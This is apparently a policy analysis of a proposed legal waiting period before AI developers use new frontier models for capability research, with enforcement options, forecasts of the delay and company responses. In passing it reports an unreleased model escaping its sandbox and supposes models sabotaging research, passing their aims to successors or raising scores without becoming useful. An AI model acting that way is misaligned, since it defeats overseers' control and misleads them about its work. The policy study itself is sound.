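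Congress could also require a senior executive to certify in writing that the company had observed each waiting period. Lying to a federal agency is already a crime, and executives who risked prison would probably ask their staff more questions before signing. But an executive who signed a false certificate because they honestly didn't know about a breach wouldn't have committed that crime.

### Embedded evaluators as inspectors

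All this requires someone inside the company. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of its own risk teams, as Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), such evaluators can observe models during training and follow the company's decisions about how to use them. They would be well placed to notice a new, unreported model.

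Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to regulators' practice of stationing examiners inside large banks. But those regulators can give a bank orders, while METR can only publish what it finds. The law would have to let embedded evaluators immediately report a breach, with the evidence, to the agency enforcing the wait.

The limits on what evaluators may publish have changed quickly. For one METR review of its August risk report, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it did neither (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, but METR could disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Under the terms Сизов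 describes for METR's embedded staff, Anthropic has no veto and can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

Even those narrower terms would be too restrictive for enforcing the wait. A log showing B improving C's design would probably contain details of C's architecture, so Anthropic could keep it out of a public report. That is reasonable as long as the agency gets the full version.

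Funding the evaluators is another problem. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. But Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm, to evaluate it, and concedes that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. If the agency collected a levy from all frontier developers and used it to pay the evaluators, a company could not dismiss an inspector who found a breach. No standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it, so Congress or the agency would also have to write those.

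### The law as it stands

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, already covers some internal use of AI models. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must also send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

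SB 53 doesn't forbid any internal use, and its reporting schedule is too slow to enforce the wait. If a company finished a model the day after sending a summary, the state might not hear about it for three months, after a 60-day wait had ended. The law protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the act, which would be useful if California added a wait. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation would have to be much higher. Parekh reports that Amodei wants states to strengthen SB 53 and New York's similar law.

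According to Anthropic, AI companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Amodei writes that the accord "advocated similar steps across the industry," referring to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators. The pledge is weaker than a legal duty, and "working with" an auditor can mean giving them much less access than an embedded evaluator would have.

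The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the federal government. Companies can submit models before release, but they don't have to. Sexton says CAISI's $15 million budget is too small to assess models reliably, and he wants Congress to give it at least $100 million a year. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Together, that averages at least $400 million a year, about 27 times CAISI's budget. At its present size, CAISI could perhaps keep the register of hashes and check the evaluators' reports, but it could hardly station inspectors in every frontier company.

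### The bills in Congress

The best-developed bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. The bill would have the government license private auditors, called independent verification organisations, to check AI companies' safety claims. If an auditor found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model even while it was still in development.

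Sexton points out that the companies would pay these auditors, who might become rubber stamps. He also complains that neither the FRONTIER Act nor the same sponsors' earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, requires anyone to decide before a release whether to block it. He doesn't mention a waiting period in either bill. The Center for American Progress calls another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, an early attempt at the problem, also without mentioning a wait. On 18 November, Leicht (2026) wrote in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that pacing still needed bill text and ways to enforce it. He warned that if nobody worked these out now, policymakers would turn to a flawed version later.

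Congress could add the wait to the FRONTIER Act fairly easily, since the bill already provides for auditors and a cabinet secretary who can give orders. But as Sexton describes it, the bill's 72-hour reporting duty covers only imminent catastrophes. It would not cover using a new model for capability research on day 40 of the wait, so the bill would need a separate duty to report such breaches.

### State laws and lawsuits

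The most contested part of any federal bill may be preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Amodei wants federal law to set only a minimum standard, and in 2025 he publicly opposed an attempt to block state AI laws without passing any federal ones. OpenAI has put more emphasis on preemption. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that a framework OpenAI published for governing frontier AI covered preemption in far more detail than how to measure models, where to set the thresholds or who would do the assessments.

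There is a good argument for preemption, because a company trains one model for the whole country. Suppose California started the wait at the last checkpoint and allowed AI-assisted safety research during it, while New York started it at filing and allowed only testing. A developer subject to both laws would have to follow the strictest parts of each everywhere, and the result might be a rule that neither legislature wanted. One large state could also end up setting the pace of AI research for people who can't vote there.

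If states' rules differ, different waiting periods cause less trouble than different definitions, because a developer that waits 90 days also obeys a 60-day rule. Congress could set national definitions of which models must wait, when the wait starts and which uses are forbidden, and let states require longer waits. Mowshowitz, who mostly agrees with Amodei, would accept only very narrow preemption, limited to the specific things a federal law already covers. National definitions might just fit within that limit, but they would also stop a state from closing a loophole Congress had left open.

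Amodei also wants to leave existing liability law alone. A company that failed to take reasonable care would have to pay for the harm it caused, and obeying the AI law would not by itself protect it. For example, if model C caused damage, the victims could argue that 60 days of testing had not been enough for model B, even though the law required no more. If the developer had violated the waiting period, the victims' case would be easier to make, because American courts often treat breaking a safety law as evidence of negligence.

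Lawsuits alone could not enforce the wait, however. A person generally has to suffer harm before suing, and most breaches would cause no harm that anyone could trace. Mowshowitz calls liability a vital tool but thinks it isn't enough by itself.

### Prospects from January 2027

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that their leaders have joined calls for an AI bill, while Republicans have mostly followed President Trump in resisting regulation. Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive legislation, and some senators want a special committee on AI, according to Parekh. Any bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. The idea may also have little support in the industry. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again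 Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

A law passed in 2027 would probably give its powers to Trump's Commerce Department, which restricted Anthropic's models in June, so many Democrats will hesitate to let the department decide how long each company must wait. The AI Futures Project notes that a slowdown that applies equally to all frontier companies is harder for a hostile government to abuse than one based on judging each company's risks. A fixed wait has that advantage, but would lose much of it if the department could lengthen the wait for a single company. Congress could allow extensions only if they apply to all developers at once, with an emergency procedure fast enough to extend a wait before it ran out.

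A state could act sooner. Parekh says Amodei intends his principles for state laws too. California, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have their headquarters, could add a wait to SB 53 without the president's signature. Trump has signed an order meant to curtail state AI laws, but an executive order can't repeal a state law, so stopping California would take an act of Congress or a court ruling.

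## Choosing the length of the wait

Congress or a state legislature would also have to choose a number of days. A longer wait gives testers more time with each model and delays more dangerous models, but it prevents both safety and capability teams from using the newest model in their research. How much a wait delays more dangerous models depends mainly on what researchers can do in the meantime.

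### Research carries on with older models

While a new model waits, staff can keep doing capability research with the best model that has already completed its wait. That model is usually only a little weaker. At the frontier's recent pace on Epoch AI's index, a model 60 days behind the newest scores about 3 points lower, and a model 90 days behind scores about 4 points lower.

A small gap in scores can still make a noticeable difference to research. Suppose, for illustration, that AI's contribution to research speed doubles every 120 days. A company whose best usable model is *d* days old then gets 2^(−*d*/120) of the newest model's contribution.

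| Age of the best usable model | Share of AI's contribution that remains |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 92% |
| 60 days | 71% |
| 90 days | 59% |
| 270 days | 21% |

Research as a whole slows by less than this, because people also contribute. If people alone work at a speed of 1 and the newest AI adds 1, a 60-day wait cuts the total from 2 to about 1.7, a loss of 15%. If the newest AI adds 9, the same wait cuts the total from 10 to about 7.4, a loss of 26%. The same wait therefore slows research more as AI does more of it.

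The example holds the doubling rate fixed, but slower research would also slow the doubling. Each later model would then arrive later, which adds to the delay, but models of different ages would also be more alike, which reduces it. If AI's contribution doubled every 160 days instead of 120, using a model 60 days old would leave 77% of that contribution. To estimate the overall delay, a forecaster has to account for both effects as each model helps build the next.

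### How the takeoff model works

The main published estimates for Amodei's wait all come from one takeoff model, a mathematical forecast of how fast AI progress accelerates as AI does more of the research. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains how it works. Its main inputs are a company's computing power, its human researchers and the abilities of current AI. From these it calculates a loop:

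1. AI writes code, so the company can run its experiments sooner.
2. AI also improves at what the forecasters call research taste, which means setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. Each experiment then teaches the company more.
3. The experiments produce better training methods, so the same computing power yields a more capable model.
4. That model writes better code and has better research taste, and the loop starts again.

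The limited supply of chips for experiments and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas both slow the loop. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a third constraint, training time, because a better method doesn't speed up the loop until the company has trained a model with it. Including that time made very fast takeoffs less likely in the forecast.

The takeoff model gives dates for several milestones. The first is an AI that can do all of a company's coding. The next is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best human researchers' taste and fully automates AI research. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI matches or beats the leading human specialists at almost every kind of mental work, so it could do nearly all white-collar jobs. Superintelligence comes later still, and the forecasters define it as an AI that is twice as far ahead of the best humans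 as they are ahead of the median professional.

Whether the loop keeps speeding up depends on whether AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Let *b* be the time that one doubling of AI's boost to research takes, divided by the time the previous doubling took. If the first doubling takes *d* days, then *n* doublings take

*d* × (1 − *b*ⁿ) / (1 − *b*)

days. With an invented first doubling of 100 days, five doublings take 277 days if *b* is 0.7 and 744 days if *b* is 1.2. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project put the median value of *b* at 1.2, counting only improvements in research taste. In 38% of its simulations *b* was below 1, so each doubling came faster than the last. More chips and better coding would make the real takeoff faster than these values suggest.

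### How far to trust it

The AI Futures Project warns that only some of the model's inputs are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo trusts the takeoff model less on how fast a takeoff would be than on when it would start, and the delay from a wait depends heavily on the speed. The estimate of how skill at AI research translates into skill at other white-collar work is also very rough.

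METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the takeoff model's dependence on time horizons. One setting controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, and changing it could move the predicted date for full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. In August the forecasters reduced this dependence by adding other ways to estimate the date. Their favourite uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers.

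A simple version of that method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median guesses were that uplift stood at 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that full automation of coding corresponded to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. After weighing other evidence too, the three forecasters still disagreed by more than two years, with median dates of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

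Three months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic surprised Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculated from it that AI had made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of that happening by November. They tried to work out why the takeoff model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion. They all now expect AI research to be fully automated in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows it down, and they give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

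An estimate of the delay a wait causes may be more accurate than an estimate of a date, because the delay is the difference between two runs of the same takeoff model, so some errors cancel out. Other errors remain, because a wait causes a longer delay if better AI models speed up research more.

### What the forecasts give

Lifland ran the takeoff model with a wait that began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement. Gould and Bostock used the latest version to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

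| Wait | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions, and he calls both of his results for the longer wait highly uncertain. Gould and Bostock's results fit well with his, but they used the same takeoff model, so the agreement is weak confirmation.

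The starting date matters a great deal. If Lifland and his colleagues are right that AI will take over AI research during 2027, a law that took effect in the autumn might come too late to delay that milestone. It could still delay later milestones, and in Lifland's results much of the delay comes after AI research is fully automated.

Lifland also estimated the effect of delaying one pretraining run by six weeks while research continued. The median delay to dangerous capabilities was only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is presumably small because the company keeps improving its methods during the delay, so the later run produces a better model than the earlier one would have. A 14-day wait is shorter than six weeks, but it applies to every new model.

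### Why the delay is longer than the wait

A 60-day wait can cause a 126-day delay, even though research never stops, because a company loses some time with each new model and these losses add up.

Suppose a company takes 90 days to build each new model. Each model doubles the speed of research, but its successor also needs twice as much research, so the pace stays at one model every 90 days. With a 60-day wait, the staff spend the first 60 days working at half speed with the older model and finish what would have taken 30 days with the new one. The remaining work takes another 60 days, so the next model arrives after 120 days instead of 90. The wait therefore delays the model by 30 days, rather than the 60 days it would if work stopped, as in the earlier example of generations per year. The delay grows by 30 days with each new model, so after four models the company is 120 days behind where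 it would have been without the wait.

If improvements arrive gradually instead of in jumps, there is a simple approximation for short waits:

delay ≈ wait × ln *R*

Here *R* is the factor by which better models speed up research between the start of the rule and the milestone. A 14-day wait delays the milestone by about 10 days if research becomes twice as fast, and by about 37 days if it becomes 14 times as fast. The second figure matches Gould and Bostock's result. The takeoff model includes much that this formula leaves out, so 14 is only a rough estimate of the speedup it implies.

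With the same *R*, the formula gives a delay of 158 days for a 60-day wait, compared with 126 in Gould and Bostock's results. The formula overestimates the effect of longer waits because they slow progress more, which leaves the older model closer to the newest. Each extra day therefore adds slightly less delay than the one before. In their results, the delay is 2.6 times the length of a 14-day wait but only 2.1 times that of a 60-day wait.

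The formula does not include the length of the takeoff. If better models make research 14 times as fast, a short wait causes a delay of about the same number of days whether that speedup takes one year or five, but those days are a much larger share of a one-year takeoff.

### The extra year or two

Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would gain about a third of a year, much less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September.

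The comparison is a little unfair, because Amodei was writing about pacing as a whole, of which the wait is one part, and his clause lets an agency lengthen the wait substantially. He could also combine the wait with other measures. For instance, Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that a 15% cap on the share of computing power used for capability research would gain about a year. But if the goal is a year, a 60-day wait is not enough by itself.

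If the relationship between Gould and Bostock's two results held for longer waits, a one-year delay would require a wait of about seven months, and a two-year delay about sixteen months. These estimates are very rough because they extrapolate from only two points, and they show little more than that lawmakers would need to consider waits of many months.

### If research judgement improves slowly

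The forecasts would be quite different if AI were slow to learn research judgement. Ron Bodkin adapted the takeoff model to test this, with help from Claude Fable 5.2. His *AI Takeoff* (2026) splits research into three steps: a company tries ideas in small experiments, runs the best one at full scale, and finds out whether the improvement helps in real use.

This requires two kinds of judgement. One is predicting which results from small experiments will hold up at scale. A company can train AI to do this because the full-scale run soon shows whether the prediction was right. The other is recognising whether a better score reflects something people want. This is much harder to train, because models can raise their scores without becoming more useful, and the company may find out only once people outside it use the model.

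The AI Futures Project assumes that research taste improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. Bodkin keeps that rate for the first kind of judgement but assumes only half a standard deviation for the second. AI would then need six years of progress at the 2025 pace to improve at the second kind as much as it does in one year in the original takeoff model. With no pacing, the date for automating nearly all white-collar work moves from June 2027 to February 2029.

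Changing one assumption makes a difference of 20 months, nearly five times the delay that Gould and Bostock expect from a 60-day wait. The figure of half a standard deviation is a guess, but models designed poor evaluations for METR, which suggests that the second kind of judgement is lagging.

If Bodkin is right, Amodei gets his extra year or two without any law. The wait would probably also delay each milestone by fewer days, because better models would speed up research less. If the AI Futures Project is right, there is far less time, and even a few months are a large part of it. Lawmakers can't know who is right before they choose a number, so it would be a mistake to choose 75 days over 60 because of a forecast that could be wrong by 20 months.

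### Nine months

In August, the AI Futures Project proposed that companies wait at least nine months after they finish training a model before using it in AI research. The forecasters call nine months their best guess. Lifland welcomed Amodei's 60 to 90 days as a good first step but recommended a longer period.

In the invented example, where AI's contribution doubles every 120 days, a nine-month wait would leave 21% of that contribution. Extending Gould and Bostock's results in the same crude way as before suggests a delay of a little over a year.

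Besides causing delay, a nine-month wait would give evaluators time for three investigations as long as METR's at Anthropic. A team may have time in 60 days to find that a model behaves strangely, but not to work out why. With nine months, it could design a new test, run it, and check whether a fix had worked.

The AI Futures Project sees two more advantages. A model that might sabotage research, or train its successor to share its own aims, would not get the chance until later. Companies would also probably release most models to the public before their own researchers could use them, which would give society more warning. This is much less likely with a 60-day wait, since companies have sometimes held models back for longer.

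A longer wait also has bigger drawbacks. Unless the law exempts safety research, safety researchers would have to work with AI help that was nine months out of date. Staff would also depend on models with faults that the developer had since fixed in newer ones. And a company would gain more by breaking a nine-month rule than a 60-day one, so the law would need stronger inspections or larger fines.

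Foreign competition limits the useful length of a purely American wait. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about 4 to 8 months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. A wait would use up the lead more slowly than a full stop, since research would continue, but a delay of more than a year could still use up much or all of it. The forecasters think a much longer slowdown would need an international agreement.

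A law could start with a short wait and lengthen it as models become more capable, as Wang proposes. A fixed wait becomes stricter as AI speeds up, so lengthening it for that reason alone may be unnecessary. A 60-day wait would leave 71% of AI's contribution if that contribution doubled every 120 days, but 25% if it doubled every 30 days.

### Ending the wait with a test

The wait could also end when the model passes a set of tests. Wang mentions this option but favours a fixed number of days. A fixed period delays a harmless model for as long as a dangerous one. With tests, a harmless model could be used to build better models after a week, while a dangerous one would be held back until someone fixed it.

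The AI Futures Project makes a similar case for limiting each company's risk, as judged by outside assessors. A company could then move faster by choosing a safer design, even if it cost more, or by spending more on monitoring. A fixed wait gives it no such incentive. A limit on risk would also put more of the slowdown near the end of a takeoff, when mistakes are most dangerous and AI is most able to help with safety research.

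It is hard to decide what counts as a pass. The AI Futures Project gives the example of letting each of three companies run about a 1% risk per month of an irreversible AI takeover. It admits that this risk is enormous by aviation standards, but thinks companies might find even that limit extremely hard to meet. Someone would also have to measure the risk, and METR didn't try to quantify it in its existing report on the companies' risks.

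A fixed wait is much harder for developers to dispute than a test. They would press for easy tests, and they could keep trying until a model passed. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing each time. If the developer may try five times, making only superficial changes in between, the model has about a 41% chance of passing at least once. Evaluators could reduce this risk by using new, secret tests each time, but they would need many of them.

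A fixed wait can be combined with a testing requirement. Model B could become available for capability research on day 60 or on the day it passed its tests, whichever came later. The developer would gain nothing by rushing to finish the tests before day 60, and a model with a known fault would not become available just because 60 days had passed. Amodei's fourth and fifth principles would together have roughly this effect.

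The law would then have to state what happens if the evaluators haven't finished by day 60. If the model became available automatically, a shortage of evaluators would let it through before the tests were complete. If the wait continued, the same shortage could hold up a harmless model for months. Delaying a harmless model is easier to put right than releasing a dangerous one, so the wait should probably continue, with a quick appeal for the developer.

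### Whether progress catches up afterwards

A delay is worth less if companies can make up the lost time as soon as the rule ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* discusses this problem for limits on the computing power used in training. At one extreme, progress would resume at its old rate, so a company 120 days behind would stay 120 days behind. At the other, progress would jump to where it would have been without the limit. AI Impacts expects the actual outcome to fall somewhere between the two.

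For a wait, the answer is probably closer to the first extreme. If Congress repealed a 60-day wait, researchers could use the newest model at once. In the invented example, AI's contribution would then jump by about 41%, or become almost five times as large if the wait had been nine months. The jump would only restore the normal pace for the company's level of capability, because a company that had never faced a wait would also have had the newest model's help at that level. The delayed company would still have to do the research it missed.

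To catch up, a company would need something that had accumulated in the meantime, most likely chips. Companies would keep building data centres while the rule was in force, so when it ended, a company would have more computing power than it would otherwise have had at that level of capability. It could then advance faster and recover part of the lost time. The AI Futures Project worries about this more for international agreements that, unlike a wait, leave large amounts of computing power unused, because companies could turn all of it to capability research the moment an agreement collapsed.

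Even partial catch-up could be dangerous if it happened suddenly. AI Impacts lists several ways a limit might end abruptly, such as a court striking it down or a government panicking about a foreign rival. In the second case, companies would start using their newest models to build better ones just when they felt the most pressure to hurry.

AI Impacts advises policymakers to plan ahead for the end of a limit and perhaps to relax it gradually. A legislature could do this by shortening the wait by one day every day. If the wait started at nine months, researchers' best usable model would improve at about twice the usual rate for nine months. If the wait ended overnight, researchers would get nine months of improvement at once.

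## Anthropic's 14-day trial and the pressure from rivals

No law imposes the wait yet, and the closest existing version is Anthropic's own promise. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it in research aimed at improving future models, though it may still test or sell the model and use it for safety and security work. In the passage Häggström quotes, Amodei calls the trial an experiment and "a first small step". The passage gives no end date, measure of success or condition for lengthening the wait, though The Straits Times reports that the number of days may increase.

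Anthropic decides which of its models advance the frontier. Since it can't see its rivals' in-house models, it will presumably compare its own with their public ones. In that case, the trial would apply only when Anthropic is ahead. If OpenAI released a model that scored 172 on some index and Anthropic then finished one that scored 170, Anthropic could use its model to help build a successor the same day. This keeps the competitive disadvantage small, but it also means that some models new to Anthropic's staff would get no wait.

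### What outsiders could see

The public will see very little of the trial. A release date shows when customers get a model, but not when training ended or when staff first used the model for capability research. Anthropic could publish both dates for each model, along with any exceptions it made. If it also filed each model's hash with an auditor, as Wang proposes, it could not later swap in a different model. METR's embedded staff could check the date of first use against the usage logs.

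Anthropic could also keep its promise without changing much. If it usually spent ten days on tests before using a new model for research, the trial adds only four days. To measure the effect, an evaluator would need the same two dates for models from before the trial.

Benchmark scores won't show whether 14 days is long enough. Anthropic's models have recently gained 29 points a year on METR's chart, so 14 days of progress is about 1.1 points, and the real loss is smaller because research continues with the older model. A dated list of the faults that testers found would be more useful. If they found nearly all of them by day 3, a longer wait might add little, but if they were still finding serious ones on day 13, two weeks is too short. Anthropic may put only a few models a year through the trial, though, so the evidence will build up slowly.

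### The delay and the staff moves

Amodei announced two other steps that may matter more than the trial. Both are the company's own statements.

Anthropic has moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January at the earliest. It wants to use the delay of at least six weeks to better protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei says no safety or security incident caused the delay, and Anthropic will extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory. Outsiders never saw the original schedule, so they can't tell how much of the delay would have happened anyway.

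Dozens of technical staff have already moved indefinitely to safety and security work, mainly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, according to Nolan, and more than 100 others are following. How much this matters depends on how many people remain in the capability teams and whether Anthropic hires replacements. Headcounts by team, published every few months, would settle both questions. If the moves last, they could slow capability research more than the trial does, because the old teams would be without those people all the time, not just for two weeks after each new model.

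Constantin notes that the announcement came weeks after Anthropic said it had reached its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. It also came less than two weeks after the company's shares began trading.

### Why 14 days and not 60

The Straits Times attributes the gap between the trial and the proposed law to the need to balance safety against investors' pressure for new models. Investors didn't seem upset, though, since Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. They may have thought the steps would cost Anthropic little, or liked something else in the essay, but one day's trading isn't enough to tell which.

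Competition is a better explanation, because a company that waits alone loses ground to rivals that carry on. Constantin quotes Amodei as calling even the six-week pretraining delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

The next table compares each wait with possible leads. For the 14-day and 60-day waits, it uses Gould and Bostock's estimates of the total delay to superintelligence. Since each extra day of waiting adds slightly less delay than the one before, a 90-day wait would delay superintelligence by at most 189 days. The three-month lead is an example of "a few months", and the other two are the ends of the AI Futures Project's estimate of the American lead over China. The percentages assume that the competitor doesn't slow down at all.

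| Wait | Total delay | Share of a 3-month lead over a US rival | Share of a 4-month lead over China | Share of an 8-month lead over China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 37 days | 41% | 31% | 15% |
| 60 days | 126 days | 140% | 105% | 53% |
| 90 days | At most 189 days | At most 210% | At most 158% | At most 79% |

On these figures, Anthropic could run the trial alone for years and keep more than half of a three-month lead. If it adopted the 60-day wait alone, it would eventually fall behind. If every American company waited 60 days, their ranking would change much less, which is the main reason to require the wait by law.

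Anthropic's scaling policy, its rulebook for managing severe risks, makes the same distinction by listing the company's own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry. The policy says the two differ because there are limits to what a single developer can do. Antitrust law also restricts agreements between competitors, so the companies can't simply agree on a longer wait.

### Häggström's objection

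Häggström finds the trial so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He had compared Amodei's September plan to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 50 when he should stop. After reading the second essay, Häggström thinks he should have written that the driver slows only to 85.

He means his estimate of 84 extra days to be on the high side. It assumes that all progress stops during each wait and that Anthropic is still six generations of Claude away from a model it could no longer stop, though he says six may be far too many. Gould and Bostock allow for research continuing during the waits and get 37 days, which suggests that his estimate is high.

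But Häggström's main complaint is that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days and won't adopt it unless competitors do. Häggström thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. He supports a position called SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander has argued against it, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, have written replies defending it.

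Much of this dispute is about how long one company can delay dangerous AI by itself. Suppose Anthropic is 30 days ahead of OpenAI and adopts a wait that delays it by 126 days. OpenAI then reaches the dangerous level first, only 30 days later than Anthropic would have. Waiting longer than 30 days adds nothing to that delay unless it persuades other companies or governments to slow down too. Supporters of SURA think a company that stopped might persuade them. If they are wrong, the company would have given up its influence over the technology for a month's delay.

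Anthropic can find faults in its own model whatever OpenAI does. If 60 days of testing would catch faults that 14 days miss, Anthropic's next model would be safer even if nobody else waited. Pressure from rivals explains why Anthropic doesn't want to wait longer, but two weeks may still be too short to find a model's faults.

### What practice is worth

Lifland, who wants a much longer wait, still thinks the trial is useful practice. Anthropic will have to decide when training ends, which mixed projects count as capability research and who may use the new model. It will also learn how often staff ask for exceptions and how much work they lose. Anyone drafting a law needs this information and can't get it from a forecast. But two weeks may be too short to learn how people behave when their permitted model is three months old and the temptation to cheat is much stronger.

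Amodei hopes good practices will spread through what he calls a "Race to the Top". In his November essay, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. After a few have done so, he writes, other companies nearly always become much more interested in those practices. A wait may spread less easily than most practices, since it slows the research that many recruits want to do.

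Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which pushes its rivals to go faster. He adds that a company can lead by example from second place. Amodei admits this but thinks it works less well than leading from the front. If it works at all, losing some of its lead would hurt Anthropic's strategy less than the company's reluctance to wait suggests.

### Whether the rule would favour Anthropic

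In his September essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic is accused of regulatory capture, or shaping rules to suit itself, because it supports regulation. The suspicion is reasonable when the head of a leading company outlines a law. Anthropic would also have had months of practice following a similar rule by the time a law passed.

The wait could protect the leading developer if Congress wrote the law badly. Suppose Anthropic had the best in-house model when the law took effect and had already used it for months. If the law compared each model with its developer's previous one, a rival that trained an equally good model a month later would have to wait 60 days before using it for research, while Anthropic could keep using its own.

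If the law compared new models with the best model anywhere, the rival wouldn't have to wait, and the burden would fall mostly on whoever was ahead. A company that wanted to lock in its lead would be unlikely to choose that version. The choice of baseline is therefore a good test of whether the rule favours the leaders, but Amodei's clause doesn't specify which baseline to use.

### What other companies have done

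OpenAI has gone furthest towards slowing down, though by a different method. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that chief executive Sam Altman told staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals. Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, reports that Altman responded to calls for pacing by supporting safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards. Altman also warned against concentrating AI power in a few hands.

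On 30 November, the day of Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The proposal has no fixed number of days, so it resembles Amodei's fifth principle more than his waiting period. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

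According to Constantin, OpenAI argues that cautious companies would fall behind without shared rules. It points to its own pause in September, when it stopped training and testing its strongest models "at a real competitive cost". This may be the pause Heath reported in August or a second one. Either way, OpenAI, like Anthropic, has restrained itself without waiting for its rivals. But OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also credits competition with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power, so the company has reasons to resist rules that would leave only a few developers at the frontier.

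Google DeepMind seems less keen. As Constantin notes, the day before Amodei's essay it credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, advertising the process Amodei wants to slow. Its chair, Demis Hassabis, had told *The Wall Street Journal* in October that it is wrong to regulate something people don't yet fully understand, and that bad regulation does more harm than none, according to 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*. He was talking about AI laws in general, before Amodei proposed the wait. He also said he expected artificial general intelligence within two or three years, which leaves little time to understand it before it arrives.

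Neither Nolan nor The Straits Times mentions a wait at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Microsoft, Nvidia or any other company besides Anthropic. Both articles are mainly about Anthropic, so other companies may have adopted one. Support for pacing among employees is easier to document. According to the AI Futures Project, more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter in July asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for it.

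### Chinese developers

An American law could keep OpenAI or Anthropic from losing ground to the other by waiting, but it wouldn't make a Chinese company wait. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei responds that the United States has other ways to slow China down and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz agrees.

Amodei mainly relies on export controls, which limit sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. With fewer chips, Chinese companies can run fewer experiments and smaller training runs, so American companies can wait longer without losing their lead. He supports three bills. As first introduced, the Chip Security Act would make exporters track where advanced chips end up, the AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block sales of them to China, and the MATCH Act would press allies to adopt American limits on chipmaking equipment.

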